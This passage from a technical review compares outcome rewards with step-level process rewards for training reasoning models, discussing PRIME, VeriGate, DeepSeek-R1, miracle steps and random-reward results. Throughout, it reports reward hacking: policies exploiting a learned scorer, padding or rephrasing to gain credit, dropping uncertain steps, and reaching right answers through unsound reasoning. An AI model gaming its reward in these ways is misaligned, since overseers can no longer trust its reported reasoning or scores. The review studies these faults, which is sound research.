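where π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model and β is a constant. A token earns a positive reward if the scorer finds it more likely than the frozen copy does. The token rewards add up to a score for the whole attempt, and training adjusts the scorer so that this total predicts whether the answer is right. Adding Monte Carlo step labels to the scorer's training brought no further improvement.

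In each round, the policy generates four answers to each of 256 prompts and a program checks them. The results train the scorer, which then supplies token rewards alongside the outcome reward. Cui and colleagues started from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model that averaged 28.8% on seven maths and coding benchmarks. After 240 steps, they report averages of 41.0% for PRIME and 36.9% for outcome rewards only. But the seven scores they list for the outcome-only model average 38.1%, which reduces PRIME's lead from about four points to about three.

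The scorer made each PRIME step about 28% longer than an outcome-only step (680 seconds versus 531). But PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps, so it took roughly half the total time. This weakens DeepSeek's objection that retraining a reward model takes too many resources, at least for a scorer that learns from outcome labels.

Updating the scorer mattered. A scorer trained in advance on 500,000 extra examples and then frozen was at first highly accurate at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it became less accurate as the policy changed, while the updated scorers became more accurate. Starting with a copy of the policy's initial model also worked better than starting with the scorer trained in advance.

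It is less clear that PRIME's gain comes from distinguishing between steps. Cui and colleagues compared two uses of the same scorer, both with γ = 1. One added the token rewards from each point onwards to the outcome reward. The other subtracted the running total of token rewards from the outcome reward, using the scorer as a value model. The first did much better. But the rewards from a point onwards equal the total for the whole attempt minus the running total, so the two versions differ only by the total for the whole attempt, which is the same for every token.

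### Using step scores only when every attempt fails

*VeriGate* keeps an ordinary PRM but uses its scores in training only when every answer in a group is wrong, because the outcomes then give GRPO no training signal. Groups with both right and wrong answers get the standard GRPO update, and groups with only right answers produce no update. All-wrong groups are common on hard problems. For the smaller model in the experiments, 46% of the prompts in MATH produced no right answer before training, and 40% still produced none after one pass through the data.

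For those groups, each step's credit is its PRM score plus the scores of all later steps, minus the group's average and divided by its standard deviation. Adding a constant to all these sums, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the update, so a style that raises them all equally brings no benefit. Padding one attempt still does, because it raises the sums for that attempt's earlier steps. Early steps also get more credit than later ones with the same score. In a group of four-step solutions where every step scores 0.9, the sums are 3.6, 2.7, 1.8 and 0.9, so the first two steps get positive credit and the last two get negative credit.

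The gate itself made the biggest difference. These are average accuracies on six benchmarks for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scored 24.8% when trained on outcomes alone.

| How the PRM scores enter training | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores as one reward | 10.0 | 26.7 |
| Sum of later step scores as credit | 21.7 | 27.8 |

Both versions, including the cruder one that gives the whole attempt one score, did better than training on outcomes alone when they used the gate and worse when they didn't.

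The headline gains of 20% and 12% are averages of relative improvements. VeriGate beat outcome-only GRPO by 3.0 percentage points on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.6 on the 7-billion-parameter one. More than two-thirds of the first gain came from a single set of contest problems, and the lead over Dr. GRPO, a corrected outcome-only version of GRPO, was 1.2 points. The larger model's improvement on the AIME exam, from 6.67% to 10%, is one extra problem out of 30. The paper gives no training times, but the added work is running a 7-billion-parameter PRM on answers the policy has already written.

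Scores from a second PRM suggest that VeriGate's policy exploited its training PRM less than the policy trained on the product of scores did. On the hard prompts, the product-trained policy averaged 0.51 from the PRM used in training but only 0.03 from the second PRM, while VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14. But both policies solved under 2% of these prompts, so the apparently better reasoning had not yet led to more correct answers.

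### Which faults progress rewards remove

Credit for idle steps comes from particular scoring rules, such as rewarding every correct step or summing values, and a developer can score steps without giving such credit. The shaping formula shows this in theory. Without the subtraction, some policies learned only to rephrase the question.

Credit for style is harder to remove. Potential-based rewards cancel it by the end of the attempt, but only if a fixed check sets the final value. PRIME's scorer is trained only on outcomes, so it learns which text tends to accompany success but not whether that text caused it. Retraining the scorer helps because a phrase that becomes more common without producing right answers should soon lose its credit.

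Progress rewards can also give credit to false steps, such as the line about "2 days in a day" in the mask problem. Setlur and colleagues accept this because they want step rewards to increase the number of right answers, and they think a policy may need trivial or even incorrect steps to reach those answers. Someone who wants valid reasoning still needs a separate scorer for it.

The second premise of the argument for outcome rewards is that no available repair is good enough. If "good enough" means improving on outcome rewards, these results are evidence against the premise for policies of up to 9 billion parameters on maths and coding. Agrawal and colleagues argue that developers should judge PRMs by their effect on the trained policy, and by that standard process advantage verifiers, PRIME and VeriGate all beat their outcome-only baselines. All three keep the outcome reward, so their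 success supports adding step scores to it on tasks with checkable answers but doesn't show that step scores could replace it.

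## Whether outcome rewards avoid non-causal credit

The third premise of the argument for using only outcome rewards is that verifiable outcome rewards don't give credit to steps that contributed nothing. This is true on average if it means that these rewards don't systematically favour such steps. But they do reward an invalid step when it leads to an accepted answer, so the premise is false in those cases if it means that they reward only sound reasoning.

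### Idle steps in one group and in many

In the group of 16 attempts at the mask problem, 4 succeed with an advantage of +1.73 each and 12 fail with −0.58 each. Suppose some attempts contain an idle phrase, and by chance it appears in 3 of the successes and 4 of the failures. Its total credit is

3 × 1.732 − 4 × 0.577 ≈ +2.89

so this update makes the phrase more likely although it did nothing. If it had appeared at equal rates in both, say in 1 of the 4 successes and 3 of the 12 failures, the total would have been zero.

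Such accidents are common. When 7 of the 16 attempts contain the phrase and it is unrelated to success, at least 3 of the 4 successes will contain it in about 19% of groups. In another 39% of groups, at most one success contains it, and its total credit is negative. Its average total credit over all possible groups is exactly zero.

Over many groups, a small bias in credit outgrows larger random noise. The phrase's credit in one group has a standard deviation of about 2, so over N groups the random errors typically add up to about 2√N. A systematic error of only +0.2 per group adds up to 0.2N. Both come to about 20 after 100 groups, but after 10,000 groups the noise totals about 200 and the bias 2,000. A reward model that slightly overrates a phrase with no causal effect can therefore do more harm than an outcome reward whose errors are larger but random.

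The zero average follows from how the policy gradient works. Suppose the policy writes the phrase with probability p at a certain point. An attempt with advantage A that writes it shifts the phrase's log-odds in proportion to A(1 − p), and an attempt that leaves it out shifts them in proportion to −Ap. If the phrase doesn't affect success, both kinds of attempt have the same average advantage Ā, and the expected shift is

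p × Ā(1 − p) + (1 − p) × (−Āp) = 0

Outcome rewards avoid non-causal credit even for a phrase that goes along with success, such as "let me double-check" in the algebra example. Suppose 100 attempts are going equally well and all of them succeed, 80 with the phrase and 20 without it. The 80 raise the phrase's probability, p, and the 20 lower it, but each of the 20 has four times the effect, because p/(1 − p) = 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the two effects cancel. They would not cancel under a reward model that has learned to score the phrase highly.

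Details of the training method can upset the balance. The standard GRPO objective, as given in *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), divides each attempt's contribution by its length. Padding an attempt from 1,000 tokens to 2,000 therefore halves the penalty on each token if the attempt fails, or the credit if it succeeds. Training then favours idle text when an attempt is likely to fail. Ding and colleagues use a common variant that divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives every token the same weight.

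Giving idle steps zero credit also means the reward doesn't discourage them. A right answer earns 1 with or without ten useless lines before it. Xu (2025) shows in *The Policy Cliff* that when several policies are tied for best, a tiny change in the reward can switch the optimum from one to another. Here, a penalty of 0.001 per line would make the shorter solution the only best one. But Xu's theorems are about optimal policies, and a training run may take a long time to respond to so small a difference. The noise is also a bigger obstacle on long tasks, where a single result is used to reward many more steps.

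### False steps that work

Sampling more attempts averages out the credit a step gets by chance, but a false step still gets credit if it makes a right answer more likely. If the line about "2 days in a day" does this, more attempts only make the estimate of its positive advantage more precise.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, nevertheless argue that outcome rewards favour sound reasoning overall. Let α be the probability that an attempt with correct reasoning reaches the right answer, β the same probability for incorrect reasoning, and p_c the share of attempts that reason correctly. In a large group, the expected GRPO advantages are

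correct reasoning: (1 − p_c)(α − β)/σ

incorrect reasoning: −p_c(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Wen and colleagues assume that α is greater than β, since correct reasoning should lead to the right answer more often. The first advantage is then positive and the second negative, so training makes correct reasoning more common.

The theorem is valid, but it averages over all kinds of incorrect reasoning. The invented example below includes a false shortcut that happens to work for this problem.

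| Kind of attempt | Share of attempts | Success rate | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 20% | 0.90 | +1.05 |
| False shortcut that works | 20% | 0.90 | +1.05 |
| Other invalid reasoning | 60% | 0.05 | −0.70 |

Invalid reasoning as a whole succeeds 26% of the time and has an average advantage of −0.26, as the theorem predicts. But the shortcut gets the same credit as sound reasoning. If training continues until the other invalid attempts disappear, the share of sound attempts rises from 20% to 50%, but their share of successes rises only from 46% to 50%. After that, α equals β and the outcome reward gives sound reasoning no advantage over the shortcut.

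Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail. A base model may have picked up biases that are wrong but lead to the right answer, and training could then reinforce them.

How often outcome rewards credit wrong reasoning depends partly on how easy it is to reach the right answer by accident. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) treats right answers from wrong reasoning as a mixture of random guessing and systematic preference for one option. A random guess is right 25% of the time with four options and 10% with ten. Extra options help less if they are obviously wrong, because flawed reasoning can still eliminate them. Developers can therefore reduce the problem by adding plausible wrong options, without changing the reward.

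### The first controlled comparison

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues measured how often models reached right answers on GSM8K through wrong steps. All the models started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. One was given five worked examples in its prompt, generated 96 solutions to each training problem and was trained on those with the right final answer, over several rounds. Another was trained to imitate human solutions. Raters checked 200 solutions with right answers from each model for wrong steps.

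In the table, reasoning error is the percentage of right answers with at least one wrong step. The lower end of each range counts only errors that both raters marked, and the upper end counts errors that either rater marked.

| Training | Selection among 96 answers | Final-answer error (%) | Reasoning error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) |
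| Final answers | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) |
| Human solutions, then final answers | ORM | 14.2 | 3.7 (0.5–6.9) |
| An ORM's scores | ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) |
| Human solutions, then a PRM's scores | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) |

Uesato and colleagues found that training on final answers produced nearly as many right answers as imitating human solutions, and needed only one to four tokens of human-written supervision per question instead of hundreds. But the reasoning was less sound, with a reasoning error of at least 12.4% for models trained directly on final answers, compared with 3.8% for their best process-based method.

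However, the same paper's table shows a reasoning error of only 3.7% for a model that first imitated human solutions and then trained on final answers. The 12.4% therefore applies to models that never trained on human steps, and outcome training doesn't necessarily spoil reasoning that a model has already learned. The raters also disagreed so often that the ranges for 12.4% and 3.8% overlap.

The researchers were surprised that their outcome reward models (ORMs) agreed with the human labels for single steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels they were trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for an ORM than working out the answer internally. Training a policy on an ORM's scores instead of on answer checks cut the reasoning error from 12.4% to 5.5%, without any human step labels.

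This is a problem for the case for using only outcome rewards, because the learned score its supporters would exclude produced sounder reasoning than the fixed check they recommend. However, Uesato and colleagues warn against generalising from this result. In maths, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so learning to predict right answers is close to learning to recognise right steps. In other domains, bad behaviour can improve the measured result, as with the assistant rewarded for user satisfaction.

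### Miracle steps

The Qwen team found many unsound successes on harder maths. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how such successes arise in Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model that they had trained on answer checks. They sorted the faults into six types.

| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
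| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares the rule true for all n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes the correct x = 1003 after confused working, with no justification | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which turns out to be the case needed | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

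Many teachers would overlook a missing check on x, but cancelling the sixes is nonsense. Any rate of correct answers reached by unsound reasoning therefore depends on how strict the grader is.

One of their examples shows why sampling the same problem more often wouldn't help. A process moves a point in three stages, and the question asks where the point was six rounds earlier. The model mistook each stage for a whole round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. It still got the right answer, because two rounds of this process return any point to where it started, and so do six. Since the mistake gives the right answer every time on this problem, only other problems, where it leads to a wrong answer, could discourage it.

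Miracle steps may come from answers that the model can produce without reasoning. Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning, and its 64 most likely answers included the right one for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems with miracle steps and 63% for problems with other unsound successes. The researchers think the model memorised many of these answers in pretraining, but they describe the evidence as correlational.

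Stronger models, all from 2025, had the same fault. On 32 problems chosen because every right answer from the 4-billion-parameter model had been unsound, the rates were 4 out of 29 for GPT-5, 8 out of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 out of 26 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 out of 25 for o4-mini. Because the problems were selected this way, the fault must be rarer on ordinary problems.

As a remedy, Mang and colleagues replaced the answer check with a grade for the whole solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point marking scheme for each problem, and a small reward model learned to apply these schemes. The table gives the percentage of problems from the 2024 AIME (a US maths competition) that each policy solved at least once in 1,024 attempts.

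| Reward | Right answer (%) | Right answer with sound reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 57.9 | 26.7 |
| Grade from the marking scheme | 83.9 | 62.6 |

Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer and more detailed solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the marking schemes and judged which solutions were sound, but its verdicts agreed well with human experts' (an F1 of 0.90), and a manual check found no preference for the policy trained on its schemes. The experiment can't separate the benefit of marking schemes from that of learning from a stronger model.

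### Evidence that outcome training improves reasoning

Wen and colleagues tested their theory on a puzzling result. Outcome-trained models beat their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models often catch up with enough attempts. Wen and colleagues propose that many of the base models' late successes come from unsound reasoning. An alternative explanation is that training only makes existing solutions more frequent.

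The usual measure, Pass@K, is the probability that at least one of K attempts has the right answer. If c of G sampled attempts are right, it is estimated as

Pass@K = 1 − (G − c choose K) / (G choose K)

CoT-Pass@K counts an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning, or chain of thought, are correct. In the group of 16 attempts with 4 correct answers, Pass@4 is 0.73. If only one of the 4 attempts with correct answers also has correct reasoning, CoT-Pass@4 is 0.25.

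The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with rewards for correct answers, using an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to judge the reasoning. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the trained model had a higher CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024. Its lead was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and it showed no improvement on a third that contains many physics problems.

When the researchers repeated the training themselves, the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose steadily. After 180 steps, the policy answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

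*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) also found that reasoning steps improved after outcome training. On probability problems, outcome training reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's derivation, copying and arithmetic errors more than training it to imitate reasoning chains did.

### Where the two accounts disagree

Much of this evidence is compatible with the study of miracle steps. Wen and colleagues compare an outcome-trained model with its untrained base, while Mang and colleagues compare it with a model whose training graded the reasoning. An outcome-trained model could do better than the first and worse than the second. The studies mainly disagree about spurious shortcuts that reach the correct answer. Wen and colleagues expect training to remove them, widening the gap between α and β, whereas Mang and colleagues expect training to reinforce them.

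Ding and colleagues, at Soochow University and ByteDance, found that outcome rewards did little to remove unsound reasoning. In three models they checked before training, 20% to 40% of correct answers came from unsound reasoning. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of correct answers reached by unsound reasoning stayed at about 30%, much as in the invented example.

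In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026), the reasoning behind right answers to certain hard problems started poor and stayed poor throughout training. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports that outcome training increased how often models that work with images answered correctly, but not how often they did so with consistent reasoning. That second rate averaged 47.4% across five benchmarks, compared with 54.7% for a reward that also ranked the reasoning of the correct attempts.

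Unsound successes can be useful early in training. When Ding and colleagues penalised them as heavily as wrong answers, the policy improved more slowly at first but ended up more accurate. Their solution gives a sound success a reward of 1, an unsound success 0 and a failure −1, and GRPO then compares each reward with the others in its group. In a group with 2 sound successes, 2 unsound ones and 12 failures, an unsound success has an advantage of +0.90. With 8 sound, 4 unsound and 4 failures, its advantage is −0.30. The policy is therefore rewarded for a shortcut while it mostly fails, and penalised for it once sound successes outnumber failures.

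This reward lowered the unsound share and improved accuracy on maths and science benchmarks, while adding less than 20% to training time. Ding and colleagues also tried rewarding the proportion of steps that came before the first error. The policy learned to leave out uncertain steps, so the more detailed reward made the reasoning worse. In experiments with a model of only 0.5 billion parameters, *Reward Granularity in RLVR* similarly found that training on process rewards alone often produced solutions whose lines contradicted each other.

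### How far to trust the judges

Most of these rates come from language models that judge reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested how well such judges work by taking 720 solutions with right answers and damaging them in controlled ways. The table shows the percentage of solutions that each judge accepted, and the last column is for the judge that Wen and colleagues used.

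| Change to the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| One number altered mid-solution | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Final answer altered | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| Same wrong answer used throughout | 25 | 54 | 62 |

None of the judges reacted to an altered number in the middle of a solution. A single wrong number may be only a slip, and the researchers didn't check whether later steps depended on it. The last two rows show a more serious failure. The two larger judges accepted the wrong answer more often when it was spread through the whole solution, even though this damages more of the reasoning. They seem mainly to check whether the reasoning and the answer agree.

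This weakens the evidence from CoT-Pass@K, though it doesn't make the measure meaningless. Qwen3.6 approved about 62% of the right answers from Qwen2.5 models and 95% of those from newer small models, so its judgments depend on something in the text. The average gap between Pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 fell from 19.7 percentage points for the older models to 4.1 for the newer ones. The newer models may reason more soundly, or their mistakes may be harder for a judge to see.

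Judges can also be too strict. Ding and colleagues found that many models, including the Qwen team's largest PRM, flagged trivial faults such as an unsimplified fraction. The 30% in their own training run rests on another model's verdicts, so it could be too high or too low. The evidence that unsound successes persist is stronger than the evidence for any particular rate.

### When the whole chain is idle

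Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, avoided asking a judge whether reasoning is correct. They cut off a model's reasoning at successive points, made it answer at once, and measured how far the probability of its eventual answer differed from the probability after the full reasoning:

CIR = (1/T) × Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here pₖ is the probability after the first k of T tokens, and JS is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. A CIR (causal importance of reasoning) near zero means the model's answer was settled before it wrote any reasoning. A second measure, sufficiency, tests whether another model gives the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning plus the question.

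Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and problem, using answer checks as the reward. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. The two measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer directly scored about 5 points higher on average than one trained with reasoning. On the other tasks, the model trained with reasoning scored 18 points higher.

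On tasks of the first kind, nearly the whole chain of reasoning is idle. An outcome reward gives its content no credit on average, consistent with the third premise, but it also does nothing to keep that content meaningful. In one matrix task, accuracy improved while the written reasoning shrank to a vague plan that skipped the operations.

Yu and colleagues found two remedies. On eight tasks with very low scores, imitating 64 chains from a stronger model before outcome training raised causal importance from about 0.05 to about 0.4 by the end of training, and accuracy also rose. Adding causal importance or sufficiency to the outcome reward improved the reasoning on both measures and left accuracy about the same. This second remedy, like the marking schemes and the penalty for unsound successes, gives each attempt a single reward. Developers who want sound reasoning may therefore have to reward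 more than the final answer, but they don't necessarily have to reward each step.

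## What the success of outcome-trained reasoning models shows

In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero had learned to reason from little more than checks on its final answers. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained to predict text, without first training it to imitate worked solutions. Fixed rules, not a learned model, scored each attempt with equal weight on whether its answer or code was correct and whether it put its reasoning between the required tags. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on a single attempt, and majority voting over several attempts raised it to 86.7%.

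Training ran for 10,400 updates, each using 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. That is about 5.3 million attempts, roughly 70 times the number of solutions that Lightman and colleagues' labellers marked.

The model's answers grew longer during training, and it began to recheck its work and try alternative methods, although neither behaviour was directly rewarded. A model can therefore learn useful kinds of step without anyone scoring steps. The result doesn't show that every such step helps, and later tests on other models found that many self-checks had almost no influence on the answer.

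### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

DeepSeek's developers tried a PRM early on and give three reasons for abandoning it:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as a step.
- It is hard to judge whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labels don't scale.
- A learned scorer leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the pipeline.

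Two of the three reasons involve spurious credit: misjudging steps produces it, and reward hacking amplifies it. The difficulty of defining a step is unrelated to spurious credit, because it would remain even if every score were accurate.

The developers overstate the problem when they write that hacking is inevitable with a learned PRM, since PRIME and other later methods trained on learned step scores and still beat their outcome-only baselines. They also caution that their failed attempts don't show that PRMs can't work. They found their PRM good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but not good enough to justify the extra computation in large-scale training. They give no accuracy figures and don't explain how the step scores entered the reward, although in other experiments that choice decided whether training collapsed.

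A smaller DeepSeek experiment comes closer to a controlled test of learned credit. It appears in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the report that *Nature* published in September 2025. The developers trained a 16-billion-parameter model on maths problems with GRPO and with PPO, whose value model estimates the expected reward after every token. A setting called λ controls how heavily PPO relies on those estimates. With γ = 1, and leaving aside the penalty for drifting from the reference model, a token's credit is

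Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

Each δ is the change in estimated value from one token to the next, except the last, which is the actual reward minus the last estimate. At λ = 1, the estimates in between cancel, leaving the final reward minus the estimated value before the token. At λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, for a token 100 places before the end, so nearly all of that token's credit comes from the value model.

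PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 and almost as well at λ = 1. So in this experiment, training worked better when it relied less on learned estimates made partway through an answer. The supplement suggests that such estimates are hard to learn because a model that reflects on its work may later revise or contradict what it wrote, which makes a partial answer a poor guide to the final reward. The experiment tested only one value model, though, and a better one might have done less harm.

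### Kimi k1.5 and recovering from mistakes

The Chinese company Moonshot published a similar result in the same month. *Kimi k1.5* (2025) reports 77.5% on AIME without a PRM, a value model or tree search. It also argues against penalising wrong steps. If a model makes an error when it could have taken a step that leads directly to the answer, an accurate value model would penalise the error. But a model that notices its error and recovers has practised trial and error, which it will need on harder problems. An outcome reward reinforces the whole attempt, including the recovery.

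The developers offer this as a hypothesis, and it proves less than it seems to. In the algebra example, 40% of attempts recover from the sign error and earn +0.82 under GRPO, while 60% fail and earn −1.22. The average is about −0.41, so outcome rewards also make the error less likely over many attempts. Moonshot's method also subtracts the group's average reward, so its average credit is negative too. The argument is stronger against a PRM that penalises an error regardless of what follows, and strongest against Uesato and colleagues' labelling rule, which would also penalise the recovery.

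Moonshot also took precautions beyond checking answers. The developers removed multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions from training because a model can pass them with wrong reasoning. They then had a model guess the answer to each remaining general question without reasoning, and dropped the question if any of eight guesses was right. A question that the model guesses correctly one time in four would be dropped 90% of the time, but one that it guesses correctly one time in 50 would be dropped only about 15% of the time. The filter therefore removes most of the questions that are easy to guess but leaves many that are harder to guess.

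To limit padding, the developers added a reward based on length. For each problem, the shortest attempt gets +0.5 if it is right and the longest gets −0.5, with a sliding scale between them. A wrong attempt can lose reward for its length but never gain any. This discourages idle steps without identifying them, but it also penalises long checks that were worth making. They introduced the length reward only after an initial period of training, because it could slow early progress.

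### An earlier DeepSeek result in favour of step scores

A year before R1, DeepSeek compared outcome and process supervision directly in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report that introduced GRPO. The developers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model both ways, and the version trained with process supervision did better on two maths benchmarks, which they credited to its finer-grained feedback. They listed high-quality PRMs among their goals for future work, while noting that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K were reportedly wrong.

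This contradicts the later decision less directly than it first appears to. The outcome reward in that comparison also came from a learned model, so the experiment compared a PRM with an ORM and didn't test the fixed check that R1-Zero used. The solutions were probably also short. DeepSeek's main GRPO run at the time capped answers at 1,024 tokens, while R1-Zero could write up to 32,768 and later 65,536. A short solution has fewer steps to exploit, and its steps are easier to separate and judge.

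Neither *DeepSeekMath* nor *DeepSeek-R1* therefore compares a good PRM with a fixed check on the same large model. R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training with outcome rewards. This is strong evidence that outcome rewards can be enough for problems with checkable answers, but it can't show that adding step scores would have made the result worse.

### How much the base model contributed

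The recipe did not work on every model. DeepSeek first tried it on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers grew longer, these models began to repeat themselves and couldn't use the extra reasoning to become more accurate. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve.

Model size alone doesn't explain this success. The developers separately trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a maths model, for about 10,000 updates, and it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the Qwen team's own instruction-tuned version. The developers chose this model because it predates OpenAI's first reasoning model, and they wanted to rule out earlier exposure to such a model's reasoning.

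A good starting model matters because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, all 16 attempts fail in about 7% of groups. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, they all fail in 85% of groups. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the *Nature* paper, similarly argues that the base model must already have the right answer among its likely guesses, and that training moves it to the top.

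DeepSeek's developers agree that pretrained models already have much of the potential for reasoning. They also disclose that the web pages used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base included many answers generated by OpenAI models, which they say they didn't add deliberately. Some of the steps that R1-Zero learned to use more often may therefore have come from other systems, whose developers may have trained them differently.

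For smaller models, imitation worked better than outcome rewards. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 47.0% on AIME after more than 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning. Another model of the same size reached 72.6% by imitating solutions from DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero's successor, with no reinforcement learning of its own. The second model learned from complete worked solutions, which carry far more information than a judgement of whether the final answer is correct. This result doesn't favour PRMs, though, because nobody scored the steps.

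### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward contains no information about correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and varied only the rule for which attempts received a reward of 1. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, and the table shows how much it gained in 300 updates.

| Reward | What earned it | Gain (percentage points) |
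|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the known answer | 29.1 |
| Majority answer | Matching the most common of 64 answers sampled before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | Matching an answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards achieved almost three-quarters of the gain from correct ones. But on the 2025 AIME, written after the models' training cutoff, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. On Llama and OLMo models, random and incorrect rewards mostly left accuracy unchanged or lowered it.

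Part of the explanation may be that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, though it couldn't run the code. About 65% of its answers contained code, and those were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training raised the share with code to around 90% or more, even with spurious rewards. But if each kind of answer had stayed as accurate as before, switching entirely to code would have raised overall accuracy by only 11.5 points, from 49.4% to 60.9%. That is about half of the gain from random rewards, so something else must have improved as well.

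The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect of random rewards to GRPO's cap on how far one update can go. Without the cap, random rewards should have no effect on average, because each token is as likely to gain credit as to lose it. Suppose the cap removes the incentive for further change once a token's probability has risen or fallen by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.10 can rise to 0.12 or fall to 0.08 before the cap applies. A token with a probability of 0.90 would reach the upper cap only at 1.08, which is impossible, so the cap limits its falls but never its rises. Random updates therefore tend to strengthen what the model already does most often.

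*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) disputes this explanation, blaming test problems that had leaked into the model's training data. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was retrained on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it can't have memorised, correct rewards improved it steadily, random and incorrect rewards gave unstable results, and inverted rewards made its performance collapse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, cites further evidence of leakage. Given 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B.

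In response to the charge of leakage, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) states that its training problems don't appear among the listed sources of Qwen's data, but the charge is mainly about test problems. A third explanation in the review is that the cap's bias is too small to matter and that stronger models benefit from random rewards whatever their family. The studies used different prompts, caps and models, and the review leaves the question open.

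Poor measurement before training could also inflate the gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained with reinforcement learning should at least beat what the untrained model achieves with a few worked examples in its prompt, which require no training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows how much the prompt alone can contribute. In its experiments, an OLMo-2 model received random rewards for answers to meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether a maths instruction came with the string, as they did for a Qwen and a Llama model. The instruction can bring out behaviour that some random updates then reinforce.

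These results weaken evidence on both sides of the dispute over step scores, because so many of the experiments use Qwen models. *GRPO-VPS* (2026), for example, adds process supervision to GRPO and reports a gain of 27.7 points over an untrained Qwen maths model, but random rewards might have produced much of that gain. Its lead of 4.5 points over another process-supervised method is more informative, because both started from the same model. The same applies to the outcome-trained models in earlier comparisons, whose gains over untrained models show little about the reward.

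R1-Zero's success is harder to explain without the answer check. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME by 10.2 points, while R1-Zero gained 62.3 points over a much longer run. The models are too different for a precise comparison, and only a random-reward run on DeepSeek-V3-Base could show how much of R1-Zero's gain depended on the answer check. But no random-reward experiment has produced a gain close to that of R1-Zero.

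### Where DeepSeek uses learned rewards

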